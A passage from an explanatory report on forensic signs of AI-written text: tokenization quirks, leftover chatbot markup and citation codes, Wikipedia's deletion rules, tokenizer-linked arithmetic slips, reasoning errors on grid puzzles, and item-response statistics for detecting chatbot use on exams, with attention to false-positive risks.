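The tokenizer always produces the first, which researchers call the canonical tokenization. All five look identical on the page. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) counted 52 ways to split the word "Tokens" with the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2, and more than 10^267 ways to split their own abstract. An investigator who runs a finished text through a tokenizer gets the canonical version, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

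Converting a model's tokens to text destroys evidence that could have been useful. A model can generate a word as a different sequence of tokens from the canonical one, which is the sequence its tokenizer would produce. For "tongueless", Google's Gemma gave a probability of about 0.52 to "tongue" followed by "less", and about 0.47 to the canonical sequence, which has three tokens. Geh and colleagues also found that longer generated texts were more likely to contain a non-canonical sequence, although most of these were in computer code or languages other than English. A company that logs its model's tokens could see which sequence the model generated, but a teacher or editor sees only the finished word.

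Some detectors calculate how probable a text is according to a particular model, and hidden tokens could in theory distort that calculation too. The full probability of a text x is a sum over every token sequence v that spells it:

P(x) = Σ P(v), over all v that spell x

Detectors normally use only the canonical token sequence for a text. Geh and colleagues proved that summing the probabilities of all the token sequences that encode the same text is intractable in general, but their estimates of this sum were usually very close to the canonical sequence's probability. Detectors therefore lose little by ignoring the other sequences, at least on ordinary text.

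An investigator can't tell from the text how the prompt was split into tokens either, because the models that Zheng and colleagues tested answered in standard tokens even when the researchers had split the question in unusual ways. Token traces are therefore indirect evidence, since the investigator sees only a mistake that a particular tokenizer would explain.

### Odd words, other scripts and unusual spaces

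A developer may build a tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another. A string common in the first but nearly absent from the second gets its own token, which hardly ever appears in training. Early in 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found many such tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a prolific member of a Reddit forum devoted to counting. When the researchers asked a model to repeat the name, it could answer with the unrelated word "distribute".

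People have no reason to confuse those two words, and a spell-checker would accept "distribute". But the mistake usually requires the rare string to be in the prompt, so it hardly ever appears in ordinary writing. It is more useful for active probing, where an investigator can send known problem strings to a suspected model. A new tokenizer may remove the old problem strings and introduce others, so investigators have to test each family of 2026 models for this kind of mistake.

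Models also sometimes put a word from another script into a sentence, such as a Chinese word in an English paragraph. A model uses one vocabulary for all its languages, and a word and its translation can both be probable continuations. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1-Zero model mixed languages while reasoning. The company added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1, the model's successor.

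People who know only one language rarely leave a stray foreign word in their writing. Bilingual writers can do so by accident, for example by forgetting to translate a word in a draft, so this clue carries the same risk for second-language writers as "vegetative electron microscopy". Pasting as plain text keeps the word, but any careful reader will notice it and a spell-checker may underline it. It is unclear how often 2026 models make this mistake in their final answers, the part people usually copy.

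In April 2025 Rumi, an education technology company, reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models were putting narrow no-break spaces into longer answers. These look like ordinary spaces to a reader, but a computer stores them as a different character. Some people took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI told Rumi they were a quirk of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well.

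If that is right, the spaces were an accidental signature. They could still have been evidence, but nobody had designed them to survive editing or measured how often searching for them would lead to a false accusation. French typography uses the same character before some punctuation marks, and typesetting software can insert it in other languages. Spell-checkers generally ignore it. Pasting as plain text often leaves it in place, because this removes formatting but keeps characters, while a single find-and-replace deletes every instance. Models from 2025 inserted these spaces, but that is weak evidence of whether models from late 2026 do.

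According to Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing, kept by volunteers who look for undisclosed AI text, ChatGPT and DeepSeek typically use curly quotation marks, while Gemini and Claude typically use straight ones. This difference is of limited help with attribution because people use both kinds. Microsoft Word, iPhones and Macs all turn straight marks into curly ones by default, so the marks may only show which device or program somebody used to type the text.

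The em dash shows how quickly a character can lose its value as a clue. Its overuse is a stylistic habit, not an error, but it became so notorious that some AI companies tried to suppress it. Wikipedia's volunteers now list it among their historical indicators. They cite a July 2026 study in *The Economist* in which Claude was the only current model to use the dash more than professional writers do, while ChatGPT used it less.

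### Markup that people paste in

Chatbots usually format their answers in Markdown, which uses asterisks for bold text and number signs for headings. The chat window turns these symbols into formatting. Wikipedia uses a different notation, wikitext, in which a number sign starts a numbered list. In June 2025 somebody added AI-generated sections to the article on Villers-Chief, a French village, and the headings "Geography", "History" and "Administration" came out as list items.

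Markdown alone is weak evidence, because programmers and Reddit and Discord users type it by habit. An April 2026 copy of Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing describes Markdown mixed with faulty wikitext as a much stronger sign. Wikitext is rare outside wikis, and the Wikipedia articles in a model's training data have mostly had it removed, so a chatbot that tries to write it often gets it wrong and wraps the result in Markdown.

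Citation codes are even stronger evidence. When ChatGPT searches the web, it places links at the ends of sentences. If the software fails to convert these links during copying, the pasted text contains codes such as "turn0search0", which Wikipedia's volunteers first noticed in February 2025. The code sits between characters from Unicode's Private Use Area, a range left for software makers to define. Another ChatGPT fault leaves the string "oaicite". Text from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, can contain tags that include "grok-card", and codes containing "attached_file" may be specific to Perplexity, an AI search engine. Because each product has its own pattern, one leftover code can establish both that a text is AI-generated and which product generated it, unless someone planted the code or was quoting a chatbot.

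These codes identify the product more reliably than they identify the model. A company can change the model in its chat product without changing how the product handles links, and another company's product can run the same model without leaving the codes.

Links can also carry a tracking tag, a few characters at the end of a web address used to track where a site's visitors come from. ChatGPT may add "utm_source=openai" or a similar tag to the sources it finds, and Copilot and Grok have their own versions. Wikipedia's volunteers regard ChatGPT's tag as near-definitive proof that ChatGPT was involved, with rare exceptions because Google has occasionally listed addresses that already contained the tag. But the tag doesn't show who wrote the sentence before the link. An editor may have written the paragraph unaided and asked ChatGPT only for a source. The article's edit history may reveal whether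 this happened.

Placeholders are blanks that the user was supposed to fill in. A March 2025 complaint on Wikipedia objected to false information in an article about "[Entertainer's Name]". In February 2026 an edit to the article on the singer Nelly Joy gave the address of a source as "PASTE_SPOTIFY_TRACK_URL_HERE". In these cases the model left a blank where it lacked the information, which is better than inventing something, and the user didn't read the result before posting it. People also leave blanks unfilled in form letters, and some of Wikipedia's own templates contain instructions such as "Add spouse if reliably sourced".

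### The model's mistakes and the user's

Many of these traces come from careless copying rather than model errors, so a better model won't necessarily remove them. They will last as long as people paste without reading and the chat software keeps its faults. They also reveal little about people who use AI carefully.

Some errors come from the model itself, such as an invented Wikipedia template ("Infobox ancient population") or a category that doesn't exist. Chatbots also sometimes add an extra letter "d" to the label that new authors use to request a review of a draft, which marks the draft as already declined. The author posts it, sees the notice and asks the help desk why a reviewer rejected the draft without giving a reason. Wikipedia's volunteers consider a decline notice with no reason a strong sign of AI, since a person who knew the code well enough to type the "d" would presumably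 know what it did.

Other software can produce similar oddities, which a reader today might well blame on a chatbot. Between 2018 and 2023, a flaw in Wikipedia's visual editor led many people to accidentally insert references to irrelevant medical papers. In 2020, for example, a reference to a paper about rat livers ended up in a list of Disney television films.

The table compares the main kinds of leftover markup. A spell-checker doesn't remove any of them automatically, though it may underline some of the codes. The last column uses the October 2026 version of Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing.

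| Trace | What went wrong | How it can appear without AI writing | Does a plain-text paste remove it? | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown symbols | User pasted chat formatting into another system | Habit from other sites | No | Among the most common signs in October |
| Citation codes | Software failed to convert links | Quotation of chatbot output | No | Still listed as unambiguous |
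| Tracking tags | User kept the chatbot's version of a link | AI used only to find the source | Not from a visible address | Still listed |
| Placeholders | User left a blank unfilled | Form letters and templates | No | Draft from August |
| Highlighting from Gemini | Paste carried over a feature of the chat window | Highlighting added by hand | Usually | Edits from October |
| Invented templates or categories | Model made an error | Newcomers' guesses, or names that have since changed | No | Still listed |

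Anyone who knows about these traces can delete them in a minute. Wikipedia's volunteers ask editors who find them in somebody else's text not to delete only the traces, because that makes the AI use harder to detect and leaves any false claims in place.

### Wikipedia's deletion rules

In August 2025 the English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators delete certain AI-generated pages without the usual seven-day discussion. According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, a page qualified if it contained a chatbot's words to its user, such as the chatbot describing itself as a language model, or if its references were plainly false.

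Heise gives the rule's title as "Unreviewed machine-generated content", and the word "unreviewed" helps explain why these conditions work. A chatbot's message to its user, left on a page, is strong evidence that AI wrote at least that sentence and even stronger evidence that nobody read the page before posting it. The copying mistake is therefore direct evidence of the carelessness the rule is meant to stop.

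Wikipedia now calls the rule "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and still limits it to the most objective signs. Curly quotation marks, a few asterisks or a high score from an AI detector are not enough for immediate deletion. This limit is sensible, since a single administrator acting alone on weak signs would delete many human-written pages.

A newer process lets editors act on weaker evidence about each edit. Since March 2026 Wikipedia has largely prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content says that once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, they can undo that person's changes to existing articles without reviewing each one. In Bayesian terms, the history raises the prior odds that the person's other contributions are AI-generated. This process may also remove some of the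 person's own writing.

Wikipedia is also unusually well suited to measuring how often people produce these traces without AI. Its software records when each passage was added, and its volunteers treat anything from before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 as human. They acknowledge that some older writing shows signs from their list, but they don't give rates. Suppose a search of 10,000 randomly chosen pages from before that date found no unfilled placeholders. The true human rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate a sample this large would contain none about 5% of the time. If 1% of AI-generated pages contained an unfilled placeholder, the likelihood ratio would be at least about 33, which is useful evidence but well short of proof.

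For some traces, old pages would give a misleading rate of how often people leave them without using AI. No link from 2019 could carry ChatGPT's tracking tag, so a search of old pages can't show how often people now copy tagged links without using AI themselves. Markdown has also spread to more websites and writing tools, so a newcomer in 2026 may expect Wikipedia to support it.

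## Arithmetic and reasoning slips

Tokenizers also split numbers, and how they do so can affect which digits a model gets wrong. Many texts contain a total or percentage that a reader can check, while few depend on counting letters. Researchers have studied addition closely because every sum has one right answer and a wrong answer often shows how the model went wrong.

### Two ways to get a sum wrong

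In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google asked models from three companies to add two numbers and write only the answer. They gave each model 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums in total. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer for every model except one that could run code. Most models already made some mistakes at 20 digits.

Many of the wrong answers were misalignments, in which the model adds the right numbers but lines up their digits incorrectly. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, and the table shows what happens when the second number is shifted to the right.

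| Slip | Sum the model in effect works out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 555555 + 123456 | 679011 |
| One digit | 5555550 + 123456 | 5679006 |
| Three digits | 555555000 + 123456 | 555678456 |

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it began with the same six digits as one of these shifted sums, for slips of up to ten places in either direction. They compared only the first six digits because a model that has made one error tends to make more. Coincidental matches are unlikely, since there are at most 20 shifted sums and about a million possible six-digit openings, so a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

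The other common mistake is a close carry, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10 and the model gets the carry wrong. In the example, the hundreds column is 5 + 4 plus a carried 1, which makes 10, and a model that forgets to carry from it writes 678011. The thousands column is 5 + 3 plus a carried 1, which makes 9, and a model that carries anyway writes 689011.

Together, misalignments and close carries explain most of each model's mistakes:

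| Model | Share of errors explained | Digits per token | Typical slip when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | One digit |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 | Three digits |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 | Three digits |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 | Varies in direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | One digit |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | One digit |

Close carries made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned digits. Some models also produced runaway answers, sometimes thousands of digits long. The percentages are shares of wrong answers, so Claude's 87.9% doesn't mean that anyone could detect that share of its output from arithmetic errors.

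### What the slip has to do with the tokenizer

OpenAI's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, leaving one or two digits at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three. It splits the numbers in the example into 555|555 and 123|456. If the model adds 123 to the second 555 instead of the first, it gets 555, then 555 + 123 = 678, then 456, which is the answer in the table's last row. This one-token slip moves the second number by three places. Gemini and Gemma appear to read each digit as its own token, so a one-token slip would move it by one place.

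GPT-5's results support this explanation, since its accuracy was noticeably higher when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which left no short token at the end. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle, but those of the Gemini and Gemma models did not. Bie and colleagues inferred Claude's tokenization scheme from Anthropic's token-counting tool, whose count went up by one for every three digits.

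The tokenizer is only part of the cause. Models with single-digit tokens tended to misalign more often overall, so three-digit tokens may help, though mixed lengths may undo some of the benefit. GPT-5 also doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since the other models nearly always shifted the second number to the right and GPT-5 did not.

A slip of three would at best narrow attribution to a group of companies. Meta's Llama 3 also uses three-digit tokens, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of how models handle numbers. Developers also change how they tokenize numbers. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) listed Llama 1 and 2 as using single-digit tokens, and Claude 2.1 as using ordinary byte-pair encoding, which can give 710 its own token but split 711.

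A slip of three digits also has an easy human explanation, because company accounts often give figures in thousands. Someone who adds 555,555 thousand dollars to 123,456 dollars gets 555,678,456 dollars, which is wrong only if both figures were in the same unit. An auditor who finds that number in a report should probably suspect a mix-up of units before suspecting Claude. A stray zero is an even more ordinary explanation for a slip of one digit.

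### A signature from 2023

Singh and Strouse had already found a much more striking error in GPT-3.5. They tested it on sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, such as 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. The tokenizer splits these numbers into 830|208|0, 352|945|6 and 118|315|36. Because the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, its groups don't line up with theirs. Commas align the groups as 8|302|080, 3|529|456 and 11|831|536. Adding them raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

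The commas could have helped only because they are common in the training text, so Singh and Strouse also tried dollar signs, number signs and spaces, which worked about as well. Separators that marked the original left-to-right groups did not help. The benefit therefore seems to come from where the digits are split.

When numbers were written without commas and their sum had more digits than either of them, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums right. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. A person would have no obvious reason to make this mistake. It is about as good as an arithmetic error signature gets, because it was frequent and had a known cause in the tokenizer.

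Fourth-digit errors were of little practical use for identifying AI-generated text. People writing in English normally put commas in long numbers, which removes most of the effect, and GPT-4 showed it less strongly. The pattern describes a model from March 2023, so expert testimony based on it would now be out of date.

### Why close carries fail

Models write the answer to a sum from left to right, so they must anticipate a carry before writing the digits that produce it. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) describes Wen and colleagues' theory of carry errors. In this theory, each digit of the answer has a carry potential, which is the total of the column sums to its right, ignoring carries, after dividing the nearest by 10, the next by 100 and so on. The whole-number part of the carry potential is the correct carry.

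In the example, the columns to the right of the thousands digit add up to 9, 10 and 11. The carry potential there is:

9/10 + 10/100 + 11/1000 = 1.011

The carry potential is only just high enough to produce the correct carry of 1. If the model's internal estimate is slightly too low, say 0.99, the model drops the carry and answers 678011. The carry potential for the next digit to the left is 0.9011, so a larger error would be needed to create a false carry there and produce 689011.

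A person adding on paper starts from the right and knows whether there is a carry before writing the next digit. They might therefore forget to carry as easily when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10. If so, a missed carry at 15 would point towards a person. This is a guess, because neither Bie and colleagues nor Singh and Strouse tested people on their sums. LeGris and colleagues note that cognitive scientists have studied human arithmetic mistakes as "bugs" in a correct procedure since the 1970s, but the work they cite is mostly about children learning basic skills.

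Models also make mistakes on different sums from the ones a person would probably expect. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared sums in which a carry runs through every digit with sums whose digits only suggest a long run of carries. Three saved versions of a model got 96.8–100% of the genuine long carries right but only 65.6–73.8% of the misleading sums, whereas a schoolchild would very likely struggle more with the long carries.

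### How carry errors add up

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of how often carries go wrong. Suppose a sum contains n close carries and the language model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others. If nothing else goes wrong, then:

P(correct answer) = (1 − p)^n

About one column in five produces a close carry, so a 20-digit sum has about four and a 75-digit sum has about 15. If each close carry had a 2% chance of causing an error, a rate invented for illustration, the probability of a correct answer would be 0.98^4, or 92%, at 20 digits and 0.98^15, or 74%, at 75 digits.

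To test this, Bie and colleagues picked sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose p to match each model's overall error rate. Since p was fitted to that rate, the test is whether the formula also predicts where the first error falls. Under the formula, the chance of getting i close carries right and then missing the next is p(1 − p)^i. The predictions often matched the results closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models did better than predicted on the last close carry.

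Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, disagree with the general idea of independent errors. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. A formula with an independent chance of error at each output token fitted their results poorly. They propose instead that small errors build up inside the model and do no harm until they cross a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, with c for the number of digits and r for the amount of noise, accuracy is:

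a = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

The table compares this with independent errors, using invented values that make both formulas agree at 40 digits.

| Digits | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 40 | 71% | 71% |
| 80 | 51% | 27% |

The difference at 10 digits matters for detection because everyday sums are short. If there is a threshold, results from very long numbers greatly overstate how often a model gets ordinary sums wrong.

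The threshold formula fitted plain addition by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but not by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow a fixed procedure, the formula fitted. An error rate measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to the same model with a different prompt.

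### Multiplication and counting

Multiplication produces different mistakes. Bolton and colleagues gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small models that ran without tools. When Qwen3.5-2B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got the tens digit wrong, its digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time. For 47 × 68 = 3,196, it would be much more likely to write 3,176 than 3,186. Random wrong digits would match in parity 44.4% of the time, and the errors of the Llama and Gemma models matched at about that rate.

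A single error of this kind is weak evidence. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, it kept the right parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 45.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, so one such error favours Qwen3.5-2B by a likelihood ratio of about 2. If an investigator had ten products with wrong tens digits, nine of them with the right parity, and the errors were independent, the combined ratio would be about 85 in favour of Qwen3.5-2B. But the investigator would have to know that one of these two small models did the work without a calculator. The pattern was much weaker even in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a smaller model of the same generation, at 69.5%.

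These errors might at least survive editing. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a reader would seldom notice one without redoing the multiplication. A misaligned sum is easier to spot, since misaligning the numbers by one digit in the earlier example makes the total about eight times too large.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a more recent model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, counted the items in long lists. Once the lists were long enough for it to start failing, 32 of its 47 errors were exactly 100 too low. It made the same mistake when it wrote the number in words, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297, so how the tokenizer splits digits is unlikely to be the cause. None of the other six models made errors of a round hundred, but they were tested only on lists of up to 300 items. A person who counts in hundreds and loses track of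 one would make the same error.

### Why ordinary documents contain few of these errors

Very long sums are rare outside tests. Even the United States national debt, in dollars, has only 14 digits. In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) found that numbers below 1,000 made up 95–98% of the values in three common sets of mathematics problems. They also rewrote 100 school-level word problems with larger and larger numbers. GPT-4o made a pure calculation or copying error in about 0.1% of its answers when the numbers were of the original size (one or two digits), and in 5.2% when they were between one and ten million. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through intermediate steps before answering, made three such errors in 600 answers across all sizes.

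Tests on bare sums may also understate how often models make arithmetic errors in prose. Shrestha and colleagues took calculations that models had got wrong in word problems and asked them again without the surrounding text, and the models got many of them right. An investigator therefore has to measure the error rate for prose directly.

Results from 2026 are mixed, but the strongest show few errors to detect. Ni writes that leading models still routinely fail at elementary tasks, such as deciding whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. Children learning decimals also make this mistake. But *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 99.8% of arithmetic problems and 98.5% of four-digit multiplications correct without written working. GPT-5.2 had scored 23.2% and 33.2%. The testing method may have introduced selection effects, but they would have to be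 enormous to explain that difference. A multiplication error signature measured on GPT-5.2 would have had very few errors to match in GPT-5.5's answers.

Letting a model run code removes most of the remaining errors. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro use code, it usually wrote a short Python program to do the addition, and its accuracy stayed close to 100%. It still made mistakes when it didn't use code or when it miscopied the result. Miscopying is a poor signature of AI output, because people also do it when they type a number from a calculator. Shrestha and colleagues saw models turn 1,337,042 into 13,337,042, an error a person could as easily make by pressing a key twice.

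Checking for these errors, including misalignment, also requires the original numbers. If a report includes them, anyone can find an error by adding them, but deciding what caused it is harder. The misalignment test is less reliable for short sums, because a three-digit answer could match one of 20 shifted sums by chance about 2% of the time.

A wrong total in an everyday document may now be evidence that a person wrote it. Suppose students get 2% of their simple sums wrong and a model gets 0.1% wrong. One wrong sum then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.05 for AI, which lowers the probability of AI authorship from a base rate of 10% to about 0.6%. These error rates are hypothetical, and students who use a calculator or spreadsheet will make fewer errors. But an instructor who treats bad arithmetic as a sign of ChatGPT could easily be misreading evidence that a student wrote the work.

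### Reasoning errors on grid puzzles

Models also choose the wrong steps. To separate these errors from bad arithmetic, Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each wrong solution into a computer program, which carried out the same steps without calculation errors. If the program's answer was still wrong, the steps were wrong. The method classified 197 of 200 hand-checked answers correctly. Larger numbers raised Gemma 2 2B's rate of wrong steps from 24.3% to 38.5% of answers, although the problems required the same reasoning. GPT-4o's rate barely changed.

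Unlike that study, the one by LeGris and colleagues compared models with people, using coloured-grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The human answers came from a dataset of more than 1,700 participants. The machine answers came from Qwen3.5-27B and from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

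To describe each mistake, the researchers started with a short program that solved the puzzle correctly and asked another language model to change a few lines so that it produced the wrong answer. They ran every altered program and kept only those that reproduced the mistake. For example, if the rule was to colour the least common shape red, a program that coloured the rightmost shape red might reproduce one person's error. The classifiers then received a list of the operations the altered program had gained or lost.

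A classifier could distinguish human errors from machine errors just by learning which puzzles each group tends to fail. To prevent this, LeGris and colleagues measured performance only on the 56 puzzles where people and every version of the models had made at least one mistake that the method could reproduce. These puzzles supplied 144 human errors and 667 machine errors. The researchers compared errors only within the same puzzle, averaged the results, and never tested a classifier on a puzzle used to train it.

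Pooling all the models gave an overall AUC of 0.65 to 0.69, but the results for individual models varied more widely. Each range in the table covers three types of classifier. People solved 59.9% of the puzzles on a single attempt.

| Model | Puzzles solved | AUC against human errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 0.74–0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 0.68–0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 0.57–0.63 |
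| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 0.58–0.61 |

The classifiers clearly beat guessing only for the two models that solved fewer puzzles than people did. With the simplest classifier, the 95% confidence intervals for the two stronger models had lower bounds of 0.51 and 0.52, barely above guessing.

Models and people both usually went wrong by oversimplifying the rule or basing it on the wrong feature, and no single mistake was enough to identify a model. An added arithmetic step, such as doubling a quantity, appeared in 10–16% of the models' errors and about 5% of people's, a likelihood ratio of only 2 or 3. People more often left out a single drawing or colouring step, which happened in about 12% of their errors and 2–9% of the models'.

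An AUC of 0.69 is far too low to justify an accusation based on one error. If the classifier's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human errors would catch only about 17% of machine errors. Combining ten independent errors from the same source would raise this to about 72%. But a model will probably repeat the same kind of mistake, so its errors are unlikely to be independent.

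The study can't establish that models' errors become more humanlike as the models improve. The stronger models made fewer mistakes, so their classifiers had only 197 and 236 machine errors to learn from, compared with 714 and 991 for the weaker ones. Reasoning effort also changed along with accuracy, and LeGris and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to accuracy alone. Two models are also very few to base a trend on.

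The method left out about half of the mistakes because no altered program reproduced them. It could replace lines in a program but not add any, so it probably missed errors that overcomplicated the rule. A language model proposed the altered programs, and its biases may have affected how the method represented human and machine mistakes to the classifier.

Before comparing people with the models, the researchers also removed some answers, including blank three-by-three grids. These made up 2.8% of people's wrong answers on the puzzles used for the comparison. The website started people off with a blank grid, while the models had to write out their answers as text. A blank grid would therefore have been a good sign of a human participant, but because of the website's interface rather than how people reason.

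The puzzles a solver failed may be more informative than the way it failed them. Across the 400 puzzles, people's success rates correlated only weakly with the models' (0.30 to 0.34), while the models' success rates correlated more strongly with each other (0.49 to 0.82).

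## Patterns of right and wrong answers in exams and surveys

A single multiple-choice answer reveals almost nothing about who gave it, because it has no wording, formatting or working to examine. But an exam contains dozens of answers, and which questions someone gets right can be informative even when their total score is ordinary. The coloured-grid puzzles provided slight evidence of this, since people and models tended to fail different ones.

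### The Rasch model and person-fit

Specialists in testing have a standard way to predict which questions a person will get right. In the Rasch model, each person has an ability (θ) and each question has a difficulty (b) on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the question is one unit easier and 95% if it is three units easier.

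Someone who can answer hard questions should rarely miss easy ones. Person-fit statistics measure how far a set of answers departs from this expectation. One of them, called outfit, averages a score for how surprising each answer is. If b is the question's difficulty and θ is the person's ability, a correct answer scores e^(b − θ) and a wrong one scores e^(θ − b), so missing a very easy question raises the average a lot. The average should be around 1 for a person whose answers fit the Rasch model. A simpler statistic, G, counts the pairs of questions in which the person missed the easier one and got the harder one right.

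Suppose three people each get three questions right on a six-question test. The Rasch model estimates ability from the total score alone, so it gives all three the same estimate, which is 0 on this scale.

| Difficulty of question | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| −2 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| −1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
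| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| **Outfit** | 0.18 | 0.97 | 10.1 |
| **G** | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Ann's answers are, if anything, tidier than the model predicts, and Ben's are about as untidy as expected. Cal's pattern is about 160,000 times less probable than Ann's.

Cal could have a high outfit statistic without having used a chatbot, for example by guessing, copying the hard answers from a neighbour or missing the lessons on the basics. Some learning disabilities can also produce unusual patterns. Person-fit statistics require only one person's answers and the difficulty of each question, whereas the statistics for detecting copying compare two people's wrong answers.

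### ChatGPT on chemistry exams

*Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams* (Sorenson and Hanson, 2024) seems to have been the first study to look for chatbots this way. Sorenson and Hanson took students' answers from five semesters of exams at Florida State University and gave ChatGPT the same questions, nearly 1,000 in all. Inside Higher Ed reports that the model was ChatGPT 3.5, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

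Neither ChatGPT's total scores nor its raw outfit distinguished it from students. Sorenson and Hanson then fixed the ability scale using questions with high success rates and refitted the model, which made ChatGPT stand out much more. This may work because doing well on one set of questions makes a test-taker's mistakes on the others more surprising. Raising the ability estimate θ by 2 multiplies each wrong answer's contribution to outfit by e², or about 7.

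When the threshold was low enough to catch every ChatGPT attempt, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of students on most of the 20 exams. A 10% rate would mean 20 false accusations in a class of 200 honest students. The AUC was above 0.9 on nearly all the exams. In the Florida State University press release *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used* (2024), Hanson describes the false positive rate as "almost zero", which is much more favorable than the exam results.

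The press release also reports that ChatGPT sometimes got every easier question wrong and every harder one right, like Cal. This can't have been typical, because the raw outfit statistic would have detected it. Hanson told Inside Higher Ed that the method was probably not worth the effort for an individual instructor, who would have to run the answers through the program six times, but that testing companies might use it.

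### Newer chatbots

Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the premium chatbots of the time. Each took two tests 20 times: a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had also taken, and the quantitative section of a university entrance exam. On both tests, all three chatbots' answer patterns were less humanlike than the students' on each of four person-fit statistics. However, these are differences between groups, and the study gives no false positive rate for accusing individual students.

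The differences shrank as chatbots made up more of the group. When they supplied 5% or 10% of the answer sheets, nearly all the comparisons were statistically significant, but at 25% most were not. Person-fit statistics rely on question difficulties estimated from the group's own results, so if a quarter of the group are chatbots, the questions that chatbots miss begin to look hard. The smaller sample may also explain some of the change, because Strugatski and Alexandron kept the same 20 chatbot runs and cut the number of students from 380 to 60. An examiner could reduce the chatbots' effect on the difficulty estimates by taking them from an earlier, supervised exam.

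The chatbots in this study also answered every question, but a cheating student could use one for only some of them. A student who answered the easy questions unaided and used a chatbot for the hard ones would have a normal pattern of answers, like that of a better student.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, looked for questions that separate people from chatbots. They used the same chemistry test and entrance exam, and added GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the three older models. For each question, they compared students and chatbots who had done equally well on the rest of the test. The more reliable of their two methods flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance exam questions. As a check, they replaced the chatbots with random samples of students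 50 times. The method then flagged nothing on the entrance exam, and most of its false alarms on the chemistry test came from three questions that were poor measures of ability.

Two chemistry experts examined the flagged questions on that test. Chatbots had an advantage where the wrong options were designed to tempt students with common misconceptions, such as the idea that table salt is made of atoms rather than ions. They did worse on questions with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. The table lists four of the questions. For each, it gives the likelihood ratio in favour of a chatbot for the answer that chatbots were more likely than students to choose.

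| Question | Students right | Chatbots right | More typical of a chatbot | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (diagram) | 96.8% | 66.7% | Wrong | 10.4 |
| 15 (wording and calculation) | 78.3% | 36.5% | Wrong | 2.9 |
| 16 (concentration of solutions) | 42.9% | 91.7% | Right | 2.1 |
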